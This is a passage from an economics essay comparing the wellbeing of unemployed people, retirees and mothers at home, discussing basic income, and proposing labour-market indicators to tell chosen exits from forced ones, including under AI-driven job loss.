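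Some exits can be a net loss even when every worker who left wanted to, because the government loses the tax on their wages. Suppose a job pays $11 an hour and a 25% tax leaves the worker with $8.25. If she is 39 cents an hour better off at home, she will leave, but the government loses $2.75 in tax, for a combined loss of $2.36 an hour.

This calculation assumes that time without a job is worth as much to her as she thinks, but for people who lose their jobs, it is usually worth less. Michaillat and Saez estimate that what unemployed people produce at home, after subtracting the psychological harm of being idle, could be worth as little as 3% of what they would produce in a job. They also cite a field experiment in Bangladesh in which two-thirds of the people given paid work would have kept working without pay. Their estimate is for jobseekers, and it would be a mistake to extend it to people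 who left work by choice.

Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review from Google DeepMind, compare several groups of people without jobs.

- *Unemployed people* become less satisfied with their lives and have worse mental health, by more than the loss of income can explain. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die in the following year than similar workers. Twenty years later the difference was still 11%.
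- *Retirees* mostly cope well. In one study, about 70% showed little change in wellbeing when they stopped working, 25% felt worse and then recovered, and 5% improved. But 20% to 30% of retirees feel that they were forced out, and their wellbeing falls in much the same way as that of unemployed people.
- *Mothers at home* do well or badly depending on whether they want to be there. In one study, those who wanted a job had the worst outcomes, worse than mothers who had a job and would have preferred to stay at home.

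The difference between chosen and forced retirement remains when researchers adjust for health, income and type of job. Part of it may still come from how people remember events, since unhappy retirees may be more likely to say they had no choice. Retirement has drawbacks even for those who want it, particularly some loss of memory and other mental abilities.

A German study of people who moved from unemployment to retirement avoids part of this problem. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, yet they became noticeably more satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues, like Korinek and Juelfs, attribute the difference to social norms. Pensioners may also be more satisfied because they no longer have to look for work. Michaillat and Saez cite evidence that job search lowers life satisfaction. A basic income that replaced unemployment benefit would also end the duty to search, so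 if this explanation is right, some people might be happier as non-participants than as jobseekers.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would be valuable but far from sufficient, because it replaces only the pay that comes with a job. Their review did not include basic income trials. In the OpenResearch trial, where most recipients kept working, the rise in life satisfaction mostly faded by the second year. The other benefits of a job may take little time to replace. Older people who volunteer for even an hour or two a week seem to benefit, though healthier and happier people may also be more likely to volunteer.

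A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner or many others in their region are also out of work. If AI put a large part of the population out of work at about the same time, the stigma of unemployment might weaken. If it mainly affected young people in a few occupations, as current evidence suggests, they would bear most of the stigma. Some studies also find that unemployment in youth does especially lasting psychological harm.

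### Indicators that separate chosen from forced exits

No single statistic shows whether a person left work freely, but several together would give a fair idea. The table lists what one would expect of each.

| Indicator | If most people leave by choice | If most people cannot find suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Job vacancies | Rise, as employers try to replace leavers | Fall or stay low |
| Pay for the same job | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
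| How the last job ended | Mostly resignations | Mostly layoffs, or no first job at all |
| People outside the labour force who want a job | Few | Many |
| U-5 and U-6 | Barely change | Rise, then fall back after a year |
| Income after leaving | Covers ordinary spending | Drops sharply, with more debt and missed bills |
| Returns to work when hiring improves | Few | Many |
| Life satisfaction | Steady after an adjustment | Falls and stays low |

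Current conditions in the United States do not fit the left-hand column. Carbonaro reports that workers have been cautious about resigning, with about 349,000 fewer quitting each month than their dissatisfaction with their careers would predict. Pay is rising more slowly than at any time since May 2021. People who would like to leave their jobs seem to be staying, as one would expect when few employers are hiring and there is no basic income to fall back on.

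Vacancies and pay would become less reliable guides to whether workers had quit or lost their jobs if AI could do the work. If a bookkeeper resigned from a firm that could replace her with software, the firm would have no reason to advertise the post or offer more money, so the vacancy figures would look the same as if it had laid her off.

Falling wages also make it harder to tell whether workers left by choice. Suppose a translator's pay drops from $30 an hour to $12, and she resigns because a basic income covers her rent. She has quit a job that was still open to her, and she might tell an interviewer that she doesn't want another. By most indicators she left by choice, although she would gladly have stayed at her old pay. Interviewers could learn more by asking whether she would take her last job back at its old wage, and what is the lowest wage she would accept now. The Current Population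 Survey interviews households for four months, then for another four after an eight-month break, so statisticians could ask the same people these questions before and after a basic income began.
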